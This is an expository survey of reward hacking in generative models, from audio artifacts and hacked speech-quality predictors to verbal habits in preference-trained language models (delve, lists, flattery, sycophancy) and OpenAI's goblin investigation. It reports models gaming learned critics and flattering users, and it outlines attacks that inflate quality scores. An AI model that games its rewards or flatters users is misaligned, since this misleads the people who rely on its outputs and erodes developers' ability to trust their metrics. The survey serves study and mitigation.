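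Tones can also come from layers whose windows don't overlap, because a layer with random weights still repeats the same irregular pattern. Biases and some nonlinear functions can also shift all the values inside a network by a constant, and inserting a zero after every value turns that constant into a tone. For example, the constant signal 1, 1, 1, … becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which equals ½ + ½(−1)^n at sample n, where the second term is the tone. When Pons and colleagues removed the biases and the first layer's nonlinear functions from one network, the tones became much weaker.

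Training reduces the tones but doesn't always eliminate them. The researchers trained large networks to separate songs into vocals, bass, drums and other instruments, using only the absolute error between waveforms. In informal listening, tones could still appear, especially in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data. Networks that enlarged the signal by interpolation had no such tones but separated the instruments slightly less accurately. The best of them reached a signal-to-distortion ratio of 5.17 decibels, compared with 5.35 for transposed convolution.

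*dCoNNear* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that simulates the inner ear. With every upsampling method tested, a pure 1,000 Hz tone produced additional spectral peaks, and these peaks persisted after training.

Neither the untrained networks nor the music separators had a learned critic, so a steady tone is weak evidence of reward hacking. Silence is a useful test input, as a flat grey picture is for an image model. Pons and colleagues note that a convolutional critic's gradient could also cause tones, but that researchers have hardly studied this effect in audio.

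### Phase shuffle in WaveGAN

In a GAN, the discriminator should learn to penalize a tone that only generated recordings contain. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, argue that artifacts are harder to detect in sound than in images. Repeating patterns are unusual in photographs, so a checkerboard is easy to recognize as a flaw. Speech and music are full of repeating patterns, and an artifact may have the same pitch as a real voice or instrument.

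WaveGAN generates about one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second. Each layer increases the sampling rate fourfold, so the internal rates include 250, 1,000 and 4,000 samples per second. WaveGAN's developers sent single pulses through 1,000 untrained generators and averaged the results. The averaged spectrum had sharp peaks at multiples of those rates, which matches the pitched noise they often heard near the note B (247 Hz and its octaves).

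The tone differs from real sounds in its phase, the position of its peaks in time. A singer can start a note at any moment, but the layers always place the tone's peaks at the same samples. A discriminator can use this to identify every generated recording without learning anything about speech, and it then gives the generator little useful guidance.

Phase shuffle makes this shortcut unreliable. It shifts the internal signals at each layer of the discriminator by a random number of samples from −n to n and fills the gap at the edge by reflection. The tone is still present, but the discriminator can no longer rely on its exact position.

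On recordings of spoken digits, phase shuffle with n = 2 raised WaveGAN's inception score from 4.12 to 4.67. This score is higher when a classifier recognizes each digit confidently and all the digits appear equally often. Randomly disabling half of the discriminator's activations lowered the score to 3.93, so not every way of disrupting the discriminator helps. Donahue and colleagues did not measure whether the tone became quieter. Phase shuffle could even help preserve the tone, since it removes one of the cues the discriminator could use to penalize it.

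The generator also had an adjustable filter for its finished output. The filter learned to suppress the artifacts' frequencies, which suggests that the discriminator penalized them. But the inception score fell to 3.92, so removing a tone doesn't guarantee clearer speech.

### Rewards that predict listeners' ratings

Replacing PESQ with a predictor trained on human ratings doesn't remove the problem. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) compared four such predictors under the same attack. The attack used reinforcement learning to train a small network that slightly changes a recording inside a neural codec, an autoencoder for sound. A change counted as a hack if it raised the predicted rating by more than 0.3 points and worsened at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility or distortion.

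On average, the attack succeeded on 90% of recordings for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS. Passing a recording through the codec can itself change its predicted rating, so the researchers compared each altered recording with one that had gone through the codec unaltered. They trained five attackers per predictor because attackers that differ only in their random seed can have very different success rates.

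The low figure for UTMOS applies only to this mild attack. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) used the predictor's gradient to change clean speech as much as possible while keeping its UTMOS score high. In one run on the waveform, the first step added loud white noise, and both UTMOS and PESQ collapsed. Further small adjustments to the noise brought UTMOS back up, while PESQ stayed low. Random noise lowered both scores, so the exploit resembles an adversarial texture in an image.

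No listeners rated these recordings, and the researchers relied on PESQ and their own inspection. In a separate test of other altered recordings, average PESQ scores correlated at 0.96 with the ratings of 14 listeners. PESQ can therefore predict listener ratings well for recordings that were not optimized for it.

Alavi and Williamson also trained a speech enhancer on SSL-MOS by reinforcement learning. The reward rose by 0.26, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 decibels. NISQA and UTMOS also rose, so using either as a held-out critic would not have revealed the problem. They then repaired SSL-MOS by training it to give hacked recordings lower scores. With the repaired reward, PESQ fell by only 0.03, but SI-SDR still fell by 5.8 decibels. The improvement in PESQ is uncertain because results varied considerably across the three runs.

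*FlowSE-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with DNSMOS. Training on it alone raised the score from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 steps, which they considered implausible. They then added rewards for preserving the speaker's voice and the content of the speech. DNSMOS still reached 3.55, and both added scores improved. They report no listening test, so it is unclear how much better the second model sounds.

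In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tuned a speech enhancement model, UniSE, with each of four rewards: DNSMOS, UTMOS, speech-recognition accuracy, and the sum of all three. Twenty-one listeners compared the results with each other and with the original model. The table summarizes their comparisons as Elo ratings.

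| Reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All three | 1571 |
| Speech-recognition accuracy | 1541 |
| UTMOS | 1494 |
| None (original model) | 1476 |
| DNSMOS | 1335 |

The gap between the DNSMOS-trained model and the original implies that listeners would prefer the DNSMOS-trained model only about 31% of the time. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that a model can raise its DNSMOS score superficially by suppressing noise. Each participant made only ten comparisons, so the differences among the top three models may be due to chance. The paper's main benchmark results are weaker evidence of better speech than the listening test, because they use DNSMOS or a variant of it, and DNSMOS is part of the combined reward.

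### Clicks and shortened sentences in speech synthesis

A reward can push a text-to-speech model toward sounds that need not appear in its training recordings. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines DiffRO, a method that tunes a speech generator to express emotions by backpropagating the score of a critic, a network that recognizes emotion in speech. The researchers found that the generator learned to insert unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which raised the critic's score but made the speech less pleasant to listen to.

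The generator CosyVoice2 was tuned with 10,000 Mandarin recordings of one man, labelled with five emotions. Twenty native speakers then rated 50 new sentences from 1 to 5 for emotional expression and naturalness.

| Model | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
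| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The researchers interpret the combination of high expression and low naturalness under DiffRO as reward hacking. The ratings support this only weakly, because the first three models' uncertainty ranges for naturalness overlap. The clicks and plosives are more specific evidence, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred.

RRPO trains the generator the same way but improves the critic. It discourages overconfident predictions, trains the critic on mixtures of recordings, and adds small perturbations designed to mislead it. The critic's accuracy on one emotional speech dataset rose from 64.4% to 81.7%. The generator trained with the improved critic received the highest ratings for both expression and naturalness, which suggests that the original critic's weaknesses caused at least part of the problem.

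*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a different flaw, in which reward hacking made the generator stop too early and cut off the speech. The paper reports that introducing the reward more gradually and adjusting the learning rate greatly reduced the problem. Truncated speech is easy to measure from recording length, whereas clicks require a more specific detector.

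### Music

Learned critics of music are harder to check because listeners' tastes differ. Audiobox Aesthetics, a set of critics from Meta, predicts ratings for production quality, complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, used its enjoyment score to tune a model that writes piano music. They also found that Audiobox Aesthetics gave silence a higher production-quality score (6.74) than an excerpt from a recording of a Mozart sonata (6.71).

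The model writes notes, which a program plays with recorded piano samples, so the model can't add a whistle or click to the waveform. Any patterns it learns must appear in the composition. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote more notes, used more chords and a wider range of pitches, and left fewer pauses.

Fourteen people from a computer science department rated short excerpts from 1 to 10. They rated the tuned model's music about 1.2 points higher on average than the original's, so the new habits came with an improvement, at least for this small group. But the critic's enjoyment scores for the tuned model's music often exceeded its scores for recordings by well-known pianists. Jonason and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the critic, not as evidence that the model's music was better than the pianists'.

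Best-of-n sampling can exploit the same family of critics. *SCORE* (2025) found that choosing generated audio by its production-quality score lowered its text-match score from a held-out critic but raised its score from CLAP, even though both critics are intended to measure how well sound matches text.

Simple rules can prevent some failures that learned rewards miss. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model to accompany a musician with chords. Training combines a reward for musical coherence, a discriminator's score for realism, and penalties for breaking fixed rules. Without the penalties, the model hacked the reward even with the discriminator. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences made it produce valid chords again, although harmony and variety remained slightly worse than with all the penalties.

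Jonason and colleagues also tested much stronger optimization by training for 1,000 rounds instead of 200 and removing the KL penalty. The enjoyment score rose further, but the pieces became much more alike, with the same notes recurring at the same points. The listening test didn't include these pieces, so it is unclear whether they also sounded worse individually.

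## Verbal habits in language models trained on preference scores

A click or a checkerboard pattern is a flaw in a single output, but a language model's verbal habits, such as using "delve", bulleted lists, apologies or goblins, are often harmless in any one answer. Readers notice them only when the same word or layout recurs across many answers. The signature is therefore an abnormal rate compared with some baseline, such as human writing or the reference model's output.

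### How a small bonus becomes a habit

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective for training on a preference model. For each prompt, the generator π should maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the critic's score for an answer y drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Written out, the objective is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would raise the average. Solving for π(y) gives

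π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Now suppose the critic adds a bonus δ to every answer with some feature, such as the word "delve", and that the rest of the score is independent of the feature in the reference model's answers. Each answer with the feature gains an extra factor of exp(δ/β), and everything else cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β).

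A bonus of δ = β multiplies the odds that a feature appears by about 2.7. For a rare word, odds and probability are nearly equal, so a word in 1 of 1,000 answers will appear in about 2.7 of 1,000. A feature already in half of all answers rises only to 73%. If a feature starts in 1% of answers, a bonus of 2β raises it to 7%, 5β to 60% and 10β to 99.6%.

The preference behind such a bonus can be almost too small to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.1 makes an answer win 52.5% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. If β is also 0.1, the bonus nearly triples the use of a rare word.

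The formula describes the end point of optimization, and most runs stop earlier. Features are also rarely independent. Any word is more likely to appear in a longer answer, so a bonus for length can increase the share of answers containing words that do not raise the score themselves.

### Length, lists and other formats

Scoring two answers that differ only in one feature directly measures a critic's bonus for that feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, did this for seven critics of the time. For each format, such as bold type, they collected 200 chatbot answers that used it and made a copy of each without it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted answer won, counting a tie as half a win. For an unbiased critic, this would be close to 50%.

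| Critic | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (language-model judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

Six of the seven critics strongly favoured bold type, so heavy use of it is weak evidence of which critic a developer used. Emoji use is more informative because the critics' results for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, has a weaker bias toward bold type than FsfairX but a stronger bias toward lists.

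People share some of these preferences. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239 words. Longer answers may be better in other ways, so these averages don't isolate a preference for length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people and critics to judge the same pairs of answers, each built to differ in one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one jargon pair, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". A language model rewrote each original answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that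 both answers carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

The critics were four reward models with the same training data and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, but the pattern depended on the feature:

- **Lists:** The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs. They favoured lists strongly, but so did people.
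- **Jargon and vagueness:** The reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, usually because they scored the worse-written answer higher.
- **Flattery:** The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to people in how often they chose it.

So a habit of vagueness or jargon is better evidence of a faulty critic than a habit of using lists. But a preference that people really have can still lead to overuse. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. If a critic learned this preference as an independent bonus δ, the bonus would be about 0.64. With β = 0.1, full optimization would then raise the share of answers with lists from 10% to more than 98%, including many that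 would be better as prose.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did.

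### From a biased critic to a biased generator

Controlled pairs can show what a critic rewards, but not whether a generator will learn it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by creating the bias themselves. They removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer won. Adding bold-type pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the new critic's preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%, and the same amount of list data raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

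They used these critics to train versions of Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the critic picked the best and worst of five answers. The trained generators used more bold type and lists than the original model, and bold type increased most when the critic's training data included the added bold-type pairs. Since only the critic's training data differed, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

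Both habits increased even under optimization against the critic without added pairs. In controlled pairs, that critic scored responses with and without lists almost equally, so lists may have spread because they accompany something else it rewards.

The habits grew faster when the critic repeatedly scored the generator's latest answers. After one round with 20,000 prompts, an iterative version of DPO produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and later rounds increased it. PPO, a policy-gradient method, also produced more bias than ordinary DPO.

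One remedy is to train the critic with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and to penalize any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Deleting all the formatted examples also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs and made the critic less accurate.

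*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a more extreme example, in which the preference model overrated apologies and the generator kept producing them until training collapsed. The formula predicts this when a bonus is many times larger than β. The paper illustrates the case but gives no rates, and it doesn't report a run with the bonus removed. The reward is a convincing explanation, but the evidence is weaker than in the experiment with bold type.

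The paper's proposed remedy updates the critic's final layers throughout training, using the generator's internal states as an extra input. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Those results rely on a language-model judge and don't show whether the method would have prevented the apologies.

### Why models overused "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They identified 21 words that had become more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human writers did.

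The words were far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This makes it unlikely that their overuse was simply copied from the training data, although OpenAI has not published that data.

Some commentators suggested that "delve" is common in the English of countries where companies hire annotators, such as Nigeria. Samples of English from different countries did not support this. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, and all forms of "delve" appeared about once per million words in the 2020 abstracts. Samples of that size could reveal a very large difference between dialects but could easily miss a moderate one.

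The base version of Llama 2 predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well. The chat version, which has the same architecture but further training, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts considerably better than human ones. This suggests that the difference comes from the further training, which included both example answers and human feedback.

A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

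The follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared how the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 continued the same 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts. Not all of these words are verbal habits; "radar" was on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on topic better.

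To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers generated many versions of 30 abstracts and paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to imitate the workforce that AI companies often use. After excluding careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favored the version with more of the words.

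This is weaker evidence than it appears. A simple test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and abstracts, but they tested its estimate of 0.524 against zero instead of 0.5, which would be an even split. The standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5.

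The preference also seems too small to explain the biggest increases. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a bonus of about 0.096, which multiplies the odds by 2.6 if β = 0.1. "Nuanced" became about 84 times as common, which would require a preference of about 61% at the same β, yet participants chose the version with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time. A smaller β would magnify a weak preference much more, and the original annotators may have liked words that later raters had learned to distrust. Unlike Base, Instruct was also trained on example answers. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that this training causes overuse, but their comparison can't rule it out.

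The overuse of words like "delve" has since faded. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In all four genres, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more than people did. Em dashes were the clearest remaining excess. Models averaged 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, while human texts written before ChatGPT had at most 0.04. Typing conventions may explain part of that gap, since the human texts include old emails and tweets.

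### Habits with other possible causes

Preference training also gets much of the blame for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

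Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on a benchmark of personal advice from 41–53% to 74–84%. The largest later increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, which rose from 79.6% after fine-tuning to 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

These results are compatible with the finding that critics reward flattery, because a critic may have this bias without adding much to a habit that is already strong. The example answers may also come from models that earlier preference training had made sycophantic, in which case a reward could still be the indirect cause. The study covers only models with three to eight billion parameters, and nobody has yet run the same stage-by-stage test for "delve".

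Imitation can also amplify a habit directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model by writing answers and training on the teacher's scores for them, so the teacher acts as a critic. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a case in which the teacher gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers that were almost never correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them more common.

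Another habit is the "not X, but Y" construction, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted it in texts from three Claude models and in human texts of the same genres. The models used it more than people did in speeches (33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9) but less in informal answers to questions (1.3, compared with 8.2). The other five genres showed no significant difference, and neither of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were also mostly from the 19th and early 20th centuries. Boggia suspects that preference training causes the habit but calls the link inferential, because the study did not include a base model.

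A model can even end up repeating a word that no critic rewards. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank answers about driving. It put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but nearly all the text it generated repeated the meaningless fragment "textt".

The training loss depended only on differences between answers, so lowering the probability of good and bad answers alike hardly affected it. The researchers found a nearly constant shift in the network's final internal state that did this and happened to favour "textt". Adding the shift to the original model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

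The same method made 14 of 17 base models collapse. Two of them kept repeating forms of "collision" or "crash", which an observer could easily mistake for a topic the training data rewarded. Standard DPO produced the shift but no collapse. A model's excessive repetition of a word is therefore weak evidence that the word was rewarded, unless someone has also measured how the critic scores it.

### Judges and literary ornament

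A learned critic might reward fiction that sounds literary but says little. The closest controlled evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models overrate jargon and vagueness. Both can make an answer sound more accomplished while making it less informative. But they tested pairs of answers to ordinary and scientific questions, and a vague image that weakens an explanation may be effective in a story. A direct test would be to add empty metaphors to short passages of fiction and compare the critics' scores with the choices of experienced readers.

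*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes ChatGPT's literary prose as "formulaic to a fault" and attributes its flatness to stock phrases. It suggests that models repeat a pattern while changing a synonym or a word ending, so counting exact phrases would miss some of the repetition. In samples of about eight million words each, the model's text had 46,260 distinct words and the human text had 122,758. Of the longest word sequences counted, 69% were distinct in the model's text and 89% in the human text. These counts show that the model's prose is repetitive, but they don't show that a judge rewarded the repetition.

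Taste also varies too much for one score to represent it well. Roongta and colleagues cite an analysis of 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. On average, each person's ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.04 with the group's ranking.

### Measuring formulaic text

The simplest measure divides a phrase's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human writing. *Antislop* (2025) does this for single words and phrases of two or three words, then compares the most overrepresented ones across models. The human baseline for phrases combines amateur stories from Reddit with older published books. Ranking by this ratio picks out a model's own habits, whereas ranking by frequency alone would mostly find phrases common in all writing. The results apply only to the kind of text tested, since the clichés of fiction differ from those of business email.

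*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) uses compression rather than a list of phrases to measure repetition. Repetitive text compresses more, so the ratio of original to compressed size rises with repetition. Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing reveals repeated sentence structures even when the words differ. However, Roongta and colleagues dropped compression from their benchmark after a pilot because it couldn't reliably distinguish one model from another.

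SlopBench combines four measures: excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraph lengths and 17 stock constructions. Each model answered 112 prompts up to ten times. The score for repeated openings is

(p − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N),

where N is the number of answers to a prompt and p is the average share that begin with the most common five words. If four of ten answers begin the same way, the score is 0.33. If all ten begin differently, it is 0. This measure needs no human baseline, and it can detect a habit that would be invisible in any single answer.

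Kimi K2.6 had the lowest overall score (21.1) and Mistral Large the highest (40.6), but the ranking in between was unstable. Roongta and colleagues changed the weights of the four measures at random 500 times, and the full order of the 18 models changed every time. A single score for formulaic writing depends heavily on its designers' choices, so the separate measures are more useful for tracking a particular habit.

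On a standard measure of vocabulary diversity, all 18 models scored higher than the human texts in every kind of writing tested, which seems to conflict with the word counts for literary prose. This may be because a model varies its words within each answer but reuses the same ones across thousands of answers, so diversity looks high in one text and low in a large collection. The two comparisons also used very different human texts, with literary prose in one and emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages in the other.

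## Tracing a habit back to the reward that caused it

A developer who finds a strange habit in a finished model has to work backwards from the output to its cause, often through several training stages and many reward signals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes in detail an investigation into ChatGPT's growing tendency to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

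### From a few goblins to one reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase looked especially alarming at the time.

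Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI traced most of the mentions to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it ((66.7/2.5)/(33.3/97.5) ≈ 78).

Nerdy's system prompt, the text the model receives before a conversation, included instructions to use playful language, which could explain part of the concentration without any reward. But mentions also seemed to rise from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that the training for personality instructions was amplifying them.

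Researchers tested this with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each task, they compared outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that contained neither. Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, naturally call for goblins and may also receive high or low scores. The reward for Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

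OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it, and it appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

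### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If both tripled, for example, a rate of 0.3% with the prompt would rise to 0.9%, and a rate of 0.004% without it would rise to 0.012%. This would happen if training raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount under every prompt.

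The habit also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4.

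Training a new model on an earlier model's outputs can compound a habit. Suppose a reward triples the odds of a rare word, and the next model learns to imitate the resulting outputs. The new model starts at three times the original rate, and applying the same reward again would raise this to nine times. Even without the reward, the new model would keep the higher rate.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned each of two small language models 15 times, with a different system prompt each time, on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They then counted uses of the word under the other prompts. They did the same for three other behaviours, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal state compared with no added system prompt.

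The further a training prompt moved the model from its default state, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" caused goblin mentions to spread broadly. In a test with a playful prompt, the model's rate of mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. The gap shrank to 51.3 points when the researchers first trained the model to respond to the playful prompt as it did by default.

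This is compatible with what happened in ChatGPT, where mentions rose by a similar proportion everywhere but remained far more common under Nerdy. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creature words, but weaker evidence that the words themselves raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI built this reward to encourage playfulness. Replacing only the word "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again would separate the two explanations. Either could make the word spread, but they call for different fixes. If the word itself earns the bonus, developers can correct that bias and keep the rest of the reward.

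OpenAI reported how often the reward favoured creature words but not by how much, so we can't calculate whether the bonus was large enough to produce the observed growth.

Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but this doesn't test whether the reward caused them either. The retirement removed the prompt that most often elicited goblins and left the model's training history unchanged. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, and it reported no run in which only the reward changed.

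The investigation also does not explain why the playful style came to involve goblins and gremlins in particular. A reward can only amplify words that the model already sometimes produces. A slight initial preference for these creatures might have been enough to start the process, but the origin of that preference is unknown.

The case also shows that evaluations and training metrics can miss a habit like this. Users and employees noticed the goblins first, and the measurements came later. OpenAI contrasts this with bugs that cause a drop in an evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

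### Turning the investigation into a procedure

The same method can be used for other habits and, with suitable editing tools, for images and sound:

1. Find a feature that is more common than it should be.
2. Collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt that differ in this feature.
3. Score both outputs in each pair under every reward component separately.
4. Repeat the training without the suspect component, keep everything else the same, and check whether the habit still grows.

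The first step needs a baseline from the same genre. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that technical terms often need repetition and that reassurance may suit a personal conversation, so high frequency alone doesn't make an expression a tic.

For the third step, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measures the strength of a bias as the average difference in score within such pairs.

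When training adds several rewards together, the weight of each one also matters. Suppose creature words raise a personality score by 0.30, lower a helpfulness score by 0.02 and don't affect an accuracy score. If the personality score has a weight of 0.2 and the others have a weight of 1, the words change the total by 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.02 = +0.04. The personality reward causes this gain despite its low weight, but the total alone doesn't show that.

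### What can mislead a matched comparison

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, so a preference for one doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student liked the small classes, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model lacks the background knowledge behind that assumption. The paper uses a language model to propose reasons for choices and condense them into a few named dimensions. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. A short list of plausible features can therefore leave out most of what distinguishes two answers.

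Rewriting an answer to add or remove one feature gives a closer match but can introduce other changes. Wang and colleagues used language models from three companies as rewriters and looked for biases that appeared with all of them, since the three are less likely to make the same accidental changes.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Each explanation names a feature and has to pass two tests. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. On 300 new pairs of answers, the most successful version passed both tests only 48% of the time, yet its explanations correctly predicted the preferred answer 92% of the time. GPT-4o, without special training for the task, scored 36% and 75%. An explanation can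 thus predict a reward model's choices without identifying what causes them, although some failures may be due to poor rewriting of the answers.

A bias may also depend on the type of prompt. The reward model Skywork-V2-8B showed almost no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts, with an average score difference of 0.02. On requests for how-to guides, the difference was 2.30. The broad average alone would have hidden a strong incentive to use lists in one common kind of answer.

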